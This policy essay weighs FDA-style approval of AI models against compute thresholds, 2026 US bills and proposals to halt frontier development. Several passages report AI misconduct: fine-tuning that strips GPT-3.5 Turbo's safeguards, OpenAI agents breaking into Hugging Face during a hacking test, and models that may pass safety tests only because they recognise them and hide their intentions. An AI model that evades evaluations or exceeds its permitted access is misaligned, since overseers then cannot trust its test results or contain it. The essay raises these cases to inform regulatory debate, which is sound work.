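The FDA's rules for medical devices are a much better guide to exempting low-risk AI than its fast track, which is for urgently needed drugs. Since 1976, US law has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes bandages and tongue depressors, and manufacturers can sell nearly all Class I devices without asking the agency first. Class II includes powered wheelchairs. Class III includes heart valves and other devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, and a new one normally needs clinical evidence. The FDA has put about 47% of devices in Class I, 43% in Class II and 10% in Class III.

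Many Class II devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days. A device with no predicate goes into Class III by default, though its maker can ask the agency to move it to a lower class. An AI agency could likewise require full review of unfamiliar systems until someone shows that they don't need it.

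Approval by similarity shows only that a new product resembles its predicate, an older product that may never have passed a safety test. Many early predicates qualified because they were on sale before 1976. Small differences also accumulate when each product becomes the predicate for the next. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub together, reached American patients through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing early. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades.

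The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety as long as it relied on equivalence to earlier devices, and recommended replacing it. The FDA has since revised the procedure but kept it. One sensible reason to keep it is that clinical trials for every new wheelchair would cost a lot, and doctors would learn very little from them.

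The weakness would be worse for AI. Developers update models every few weeks or months, and two models of similar size and design can have very different capabilities. Suppose the agency fast-tracks any update that raises a model's score on some measure by no more than 10%. After ten updates the score could be 2.6 times the original, and after twenty 6.7 times, without a full review. The agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that passed a full review. Developers would then need full reviews more often, including for some updates that turned out to be harmless.

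### Four systems at the agency's door

Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 specialised chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in that time. Its developers wouldn't need the fast-track form under the 2024 bill, because the model is far below the threshold for medium concern. The form matters only for a weather system that would otherwise need a permit, most likely because its developers built it on a large general-purpose model. Developers should therefore have to state on the form what the system is built on before they describe its purpose.

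The next case is a bank that fine-tunes an approved model, training it a little further to answer customers' questions. ControlAI's proposed regulator would automatically approve the result unless the bank had made the model significantly more capable. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold few banks would come near.

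Yet fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) got past those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The bank's version might be no more capable than the original but much more likely to help a criminal. A sensible fast track would require the bank to repeat the safety tests that the original model passed, which would cost much less than a full review.

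A distilled model is harder. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so that it picks up many of the large model's skills at a fraction of the cost. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens from a frontier model needs

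6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

That is about an eighth of the 2024 bill's lowest threshold, so the agency would initially treat the model as low-concern and its developer would file nothing. New York's legislature anticipated this problem. The bill it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The legislature has since repealed and rewritten that part of the law, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The original provision probably would not have covered the model in this example anyway, because at the prices assumed above its training would cost well under $1 million. An agency could instead require every developer to declare which models had supplied its training data. Honest developers could comply easily, but a developer that had copied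 a rival model's answers without permission would have a strong incentive to lie.

A new frontier model would not qualify for the fast-track form. Under the 2024 bill, its developer would need one permit before training and another before deployment. Review would take about four months in total if the judges took their full 60 days each time and considered the hardware and weights permits alongside these two. The 2025 bill would let the developer train first and apply afterwards. ControlAI would require a licence before any training run planned to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

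A rival that matches this model six months later would probably want to argue that its own model is substantially equivalent. Officials should be reluctant to agree, because an approval rests partly on the first company's security and safeguards, which the rival may not have even if its model gets the same benchmark scores.

### How a compute threshold erodes

A threshold written in FLOP becomes less reliable as developers find better algorithms. If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train will take 10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>t</sup> FLOP after *t* years.

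| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The lowest rate is Larsen's estimate from 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. At three times a year, the compute needed to match a model covered by an American-style threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> falls almost to the EU's lower threshold within two years. At six times a year, an equally capable model would count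 as low-concern under the 2024 bill within three years.

Cheaper chips and larger budgets push more developers over the compute threshold. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An agency that never changed its threshold would spend more of its time on models that had become ordinary, while new models with the same abilities fell below it.

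Larsen wanted an international body to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored compute so that it stayed below what a dangerous system would require. At his rate of a 2.5-fold reduction each year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would fall to 10<sup>24</sup> in about five years. By then, far more companies could afford a run of that size, and most of the systems they trained would be harmless, but the agency would still have to screen them all with the fast-track form.

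Another remedy is to let officials revise the threshold. In comments on a Californian report, the Institute for Law & AI recommended periodic reviews, a clause stating the law's purpose, and a designated body with enough information and expertise to update the threshold. The 2024 bill requires a review by 1 September each year, but Mowshowitz pointed out that officials only have to correct thresholds that are inadequate. He wanted them to also check whether each threshold was still necessary. Otherwise the agency would tend to accumulate duties that no longer served a purpose. Letting officials revise thresholds also gives companies a reason to lobby them every year.

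Legislators could instead define the covered models by their distance from the frontier, as the 2024 bill partly does. This definition never goes out of date, but it can stop covering models that are still dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a better model.

The agency could also test a sample of the models below the threshold to check whether the threshold was still in the right place and to catch some undeclared distilled models. But it would need spare examiners and a way to find the models, since developers don't have to report models below the threshold.

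## The case for approval before release without a pause

Some supporters of an FDA-style agency would require approval for each new frontier model but wouldn't halt development while the government sets the agency up. Developers would keep training and selling models under existing law until the requirement took effect.

Two witnesses proposed versions of this idea to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment, as Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Altman wanted an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to have the power to revoke the licence, according to the AI Now Institute. Because Marcus's review depends on deployment and Altman's licence on capability, a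 powerful model used only by a company's own engineers would need a licence under Altman's proposal but might never be reviewed under Marcus's.

Altman also told the senators that he wasn't sure what anyone would do after a six-month pause, and that audits and safety standards mattered more. But Marcus had signed the open letter that called for a pause, so it is possible to want both a pause and approval before release.

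### Why review models at release

The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA has the most power just before a drug goes on sale, because the drug needs its approval, and much less afterwards. Without a similar requirement for AI, officials usually act only after a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has exposed some harm, when it is often too late to repair it. Large technology companies can treat the resulting fines as an ordinary cost.

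Approval also produces knowledge. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies already do red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but each company chooses its own methods and measures of success. Drug companies and FDA staff agree on a trial's endpoints, the results that will show whether the drug works. An AI agency could likewise agree with a developer beforehand on which tests a model would take and which scores would fail. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to share the analysis behind its approvals, so outside scientists can check it.

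The institute doesn't say whether the United States should create an AI agency. It worries that approval could become a formality that distracts officials from enforcing existing laws.

Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, explain why mandatory tests work better when the regulator can also refuse the product. A regulator with a veto has a reason to specify the tests and check that companies do them properly. A company that expects officials to be stricter than its own managers has a reason to test more. It also wants those officials to trust it when it returns with its next product. The incentive to earn trust should be strong in AI, because the leading developers release new models several times a year.

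Drug law offers a precedent for tightening approval without a pause. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs worked, but it let companies keep selling drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Experts reviewed more than 3,000 of these products, and by 1984 the FDA had found nearly a third ineffective. Patients kept access to the effective drugs in the meantime, but some took ineffective ones for up to two decades. An AI agency that opened without a pause would inherit a similar backlog of models already in use.

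### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that make the FDA's method workable and ask how well frontier AI meets them:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying models |
| Companies the regulator can identify | Patents and trials reveal them | The main developers are well known, but the companies that adapt their models are harder to track |
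| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know most of the side effects to look for | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests the regulator can observe | Companies register their trials | Companies do much of their testing in private |
| Development the regulator can detect | A secret drug is hard to sell | Large training runs need large data centres, but small modifications don't |
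| An industry of manageable size | Few companies work on any one disease | Few companies can afford frontier training, though costs may fall |

AI comes closest to meeting the conditions on industry size and the detection of large training runs. An AI product is harder to define than a drug. A molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. If someone fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools, the earlier test results may no longer apply, and somebody has to decide whether the modified version counts as a new product.

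Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Researchers have long known how to measure liver damage from drugs, but they have no comparable experience of AI disasters. Examiners also tend to test for the dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

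Enforcement takes a lot of people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but officials gained the power to review drugs before sale only in the 1930s. Lighter rules on reporting and testing could similarly teach AI regulators how to run an approval system. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, as supporters of a regulatory pause fear, that the most severe harms might come before regulators have learned enough, and that the world might find it hard to recover.

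### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared vetting AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs. Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a new version in private on 2 June.

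BGR describes the final order as scaled back, but Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the rejected draft was "nearly identical". A small but important cut could explain both descriptions.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is far from an FDA for AI. It gave officials 60 days to design a system that would work as follows:

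1. Federal agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how well models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
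4. The developer may work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part at any step. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The 30 days come before a limited release to selected partners, and the order sets no waiting period before the public release. This arrangement makes sense for cybersecurity. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, banks and utilities can repair them before criminals get a similar model. The order also directs the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. This can work without giving any official a veto, provided that developers cooperate and engineers can fix the flaws in time.

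The approach offers much less protection against other dangers. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify on that ground, and software patches can't protect people from such a weapon. Even if officials found a model extremely dangerous, the order would give them no power to block its release. They would have to use other laws, which the order leaves in force, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models.

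BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point. Officials may well learn how to examine models through it, but only from developers that choose to participate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

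The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, but the developer wouldn't need approval for the release.

Larger companies would have more duties. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. It would also normally report to the Commerce Department every three months on the risks of using its models internally. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was managing catastrophic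 risks adequately. The bill defines adequate management as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh those risks. This standard is closer to the FDA's than those in most AI proposals.

The verifier could recommend changes but couldn't hold back a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

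This still reverses the burden of proof in drug law, which keeps a drug off the market when the evidence is unclear. A frontier model would stay on the market unless the Secretary found a present or impending catastrophic risk. If the company challenged a provisional order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also make a later approval system harder to build. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it to keep up with better algorithms. States couldn't require approval before a model's release to guard against catastrophic risks. Emergency orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Depending on how courts read that provision, it could limit the use of export controls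 as a substitute.

Ordinary violations of the reporting and verification duties would cost up to $1 million a day. A single violation lasting a year would therefore cost at most $365 million, less than 2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. In line with the AI Now Institute's argument about fines, a company hoping to get ahead of its rivals might well accept that cost.

The bill's timetable shows how its sponsors would manage without a pause. The department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, and the first report could come up to six months later. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a licence immediately, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law. Emergency orders have no such delay, so the Secretary could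 stop a model on the first day, but would have to rely on CAISI and other existing evaluators to identify which one.

### Which designs could refuse a model

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which would create a true approval requirement, is a useful comparison for the measures that came later:

| Design | Mandatory? | Who tests? | Who can block a model? | Deadline | Whom does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
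| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Yes | Developers, with private evaluators to help officials | The agency, by refusing a permit | 60 days for each review | Developers of high-concern systems |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | Up to 30 days of early access | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Developers, auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | Verifiers report at least every six months | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger companies |
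| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Internal and external auditors | Only the company itself | None that binds | The six companies whose leaders signed |

Only the 2024 bill would keep a frontier model off the market by default. The FRONTIER Act could stop one in an emergency. The executive order could delay a release if the developer agreed, and the accord could lead to a critical audit, which the company could ignore.

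Trump signed the accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for future regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. An auditor's findings might still matter to investors and customers if the companies publish them.

Some company leaders had already proposed their own forms of oversight. In June, Amodei proposed a model based on aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later, so an AI regulator based on this model could have a real veto. But the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, as it did for Boeing's 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An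 AI regulator with a veto could make the same mistake if it relied too heavily on developers' own tests. Amodei's November outline would also give the government the power to block unsafe models.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a body funded by the industry. Such a body can have power over companies if the law requires them to submit to it. For example, American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can still ban them from the profession. But funding a regulator gives companies some influence over it. The AI Now Institute notes that drug companies pay fees that support the FDA's reviews, and that the agency regularly has to account to them for its budget. The institute considers this a significant weakness.

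Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several narrower measures proposed by members of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organisations that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. Standards and tests amount to an approval system only if the law forbids the release of a model that fails.

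### Congress after the midterm elections

In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI rules and that Trump still opposed regulation. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. But Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that there was essentially no time left to pass anything before the elections.

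Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was already revising it and might proceed without him. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would require audits and disclosures when companies use AI to help build new models. None of the reported changes would require approval before release.

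Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and enforceable standards written by NIST, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of four Republican senators. Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree about whether AI companies should need licences or federal charters.

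AP reported that lawmakers in early December were considering safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, but hadn't agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. Voters may also push for rules, since 64% of Americans said in a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast.

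Purser's optimism seems reasonable for audits and incident reports, which have support in both parties. A law that let officials refuse to approve a model would be much harder to pass while Trump is president, because his own order disclaims any such requirement.

### The objection about training and internal use

Slow progress in Congress has given pause advocates a new argument. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

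Pause advocates also object that requiring approval at release does nothing about the earlier stages of development. Carpenter and Ezell make the related point that a drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. The model might also do harm by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that this happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. An approval requirement that applied only to public releases wouldn't have covered that test.

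Internal use also weakens the regulator's leverage. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write software and build the next model. If the regulator refused to approve the release, the company might keep using the model in-house, where outside researchers couldn't study it. The company would lose sales, which matter a great deal to a business with enormous computing bills, but it might accept the loss if the model gave it a large enough lead.

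One reply is to require approval earlier. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would require a permit before training, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for the data centres where developers train and store their models. But officials would have less evidence to judge, as with any review before training.

Another reply is to regulate internal use without requiring approval for it. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make verifiers assess the risks of internal use, and its emergency orders could stop training as well as release. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to go further and add rules on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Such rules could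 require a developer to isolate a model during dangerous tests and prove that the isolation works.

Supporters can also argue that requiring approval at release changes what companies do beforehand. A developer that expects to defend its model to officials has a reason to record how it behaved during training and to fix problems early, when changes are easier. This argument works for models a company intends to sell, but not for those it plans to keep for itself.

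These additions would bring approval much closer to what pause advocates want once the agency is working. The two sides would still disagree about the years before it opens. Emergency powers can stop a model only after someone has noticed the danger, and a new agency may not know what to look for. A general halt would hold back a dangerous model even if nobody had noticed the danger, but it would also hold back every other new frontier model, including safe and useful ones.

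## The case for a total stop

Supporters of a total stop think an approval agency is the wrong tool, because nobody could yet tell it which models to approve. A model's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Nobody can reliably read those numbers to find out how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

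Advocates of a total stop include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Its best-known members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, defended a halt of several decades in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, written for a 2023 debate week. He called humanity "radically unprepared" for smarter-than-human AI and wanted time to build up alignment research and develop less opaque kinds of AI.

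### Why an agency couldn't know what to approve

A capable model might behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers already have some evidence that models recognise tests. Suppose that one in ten of the models submitted to an agency is dangerous, and that 95% of the safe models pass its tests but only 20% of the dangerous ones do. About 2% of the models that pass will then be dangerous. But if the dangerous models recognise the tests and pass as often as the safe ones, 10% of the models that pass will be dangerous, the same share as before testing. Even Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite halt, argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that developers might be unable for decades to meet a demand for proof of safety, because a model could hide its intentions.

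A model may also do harm before its developer applies for approval, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, officials have to control everyone who runs it as well as anyone training another, which requires much more invasive measures.

An agency could avoid this by requiring permission before training, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have done, but the agency's officials would then have no model to examine. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model could do, but like Larsen, they think nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities.

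Even a careful agency under pressure will probably approve a dangerous model eventually if it makes enough decisions. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model can appeal, lobby and apply again after a rejection, so officials would have to reject a dangerous model every time. If they had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous model and received 20 such models a year, the chance of at least one wrong approval within five years would be 63%. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they wouldn't be, and nobody knows the real error rate.

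If officials couldn't judge a model, they might judge the company instead, and the 2024 bill told them to consider an applicant's reputation. Bensinger sees little value in judging the company. He argues that a responsible company might avoid causing a disaster itself but would have no safe way to use its system to prevent others from causing one, so it would help no more than if it had shut down.

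The strongest of these arguments is that models may behave well only when they are being tested. If tests were reliable, developers could train models in small steps on isolated computers, testing at each step, which would greatly reduce the danger before they apply for approval. Officials under pressure could also cite a failed test. If tests are unreliable, neither earlier review nor braver officials would help much. The argument is weaker for models too limited to plan a deception, because their test results are still informative. Its supporters therefore have to decide how capable a model must be before its test results can't be trusted, and they admit they don't know.

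### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by setting a very low limit. Their draft is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join. It sorts training runs by compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
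| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions |
| Further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on compute is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in most American bills. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using those models, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could recall every copy. Bensinger warned in 2023 that governments might one day have to ban new systems of GPT-4's size. The draft goes further, since its limit is less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

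To enforce the limit, governments would move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years for one of 10<sup>24</sup>, so small groups of chips outside the monitored buildings would be of little use for a forbidden run.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which an approval agency normally wouldn't regulate. Without that restriction, Scher and colleagues estimate, officials would have to cut the 16-chip limit by two-thirds each year to keep up with better algorithms. After four years the limit would be about a fifth of one H100, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's computing power. Scher and colleagues don't think governments should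 monitor people's home computers, so they regret slowing the research but see no alternative.

The agreement's technical body could still allow some larger runs by exempting medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work it considered safe. How much other work could continue would depend on how well inspectors could check what chips were doing, according to *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

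A total stop would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They consider these drawbacks acceptable even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI able to outperform people at every task. But the argument also depends on how much a stop would reduce the danger, and countries that didn't take part could undermine the stop.

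MIRI's members differ on how to begin. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller steps that only preserve the option of a shutdown, because they think the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues see no political will for the full agreement yet, so they describe a possible gradual route that starts with joint declarations and shared information.

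### Stops with and without an exit

A ban with no end date isn't necessarily meant to last forever. The MIRI agreement would have unlimited duration, but its drafters expect governments to lift the restrictions eventually. They suggest several conditions:

- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field
- experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence
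- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- any further development takes place in a single project that the whole world can monitor

Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and to the power that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also proposes a ban that could be lifted. It would prohibit developing superintelligence at least until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could do it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in a poll by the organisers,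 64% of respondents agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

The statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It also leaves open how far below superintelligence developers would have to stop. A company could sign it and keep training better models, provided it didn't regard them as steps towards superintelligence. The MIRI draft closes this gap by treating any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

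Sanders and Casar would lift their pause once a regulator was working, but their ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built, according to the sponsors' press release, published in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

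In practice, "permanent" means until Congress repeals the law. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill would give developers no standard to meet. Even if scientists agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, the department couldn't approve it. Some of the bill's supporters may not want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times.

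No vote on the bill has been reported. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again. They wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats did win, but their best-placed AI bill is the FRONTIER Act, which wouldn't ban superintelligence. Trump, who could veto any ban, told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

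### An agency that refuses by default

The best reply to supporters of a total stop is that an agency doesn't have to approve anything. It could refuse every frontier model until a developer made a successful safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can make such a case today, the agency would refuse every application, and the effect would be the same as a ban. If they are wrong, or if researchers make a breakthrough, the agency would already have experts to judge the evidence. A ban without an agency would leave that judgement to legislators.

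Manheim came close to this position in his reply to Bensinger. He wrote that they agreed if Bensinger's long pause meant an indefinite moratorium on larger models, though carrying it out would require a global system of governance. He expected several years of pause, with regular reviews, to show either that safety was possible, that researchers needed much longer, or that it was impossible. He also thought that, whatever the risk, others should be able to check developers' safety claims.

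An FDA-style agency would have the same effect as a total stop only if it could refuse training as well as release, and if developers could not proceed without its explicit approval. The FDA lets human trials begin after 30 days unless it objects. An AI agency that copied this rule would allow a dangerous training run if its staff failed to review it in time. The agency would also have to keep lowering its compute threshold as training methods improved.

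The MIRI draft already includes much of what defenders of an agency want. A technical body reviews medium-sized training runs and tests the resulting models, and the member countries hold a review conference every three years. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about large models and what would justify allowing them.

An agency judges one application at a time, so a single company with a convincing safety case could train its model while the rest of the field remained unsafe. Under MIRI's conditions, governments would wait until the whole field had a good record. The Statement on Superintelligence would also require public support, which a safety regulator normally doesn't consider. A perfectly controllable superintelligence that put most people out of work might pass a safety review even if the public didn't want it.

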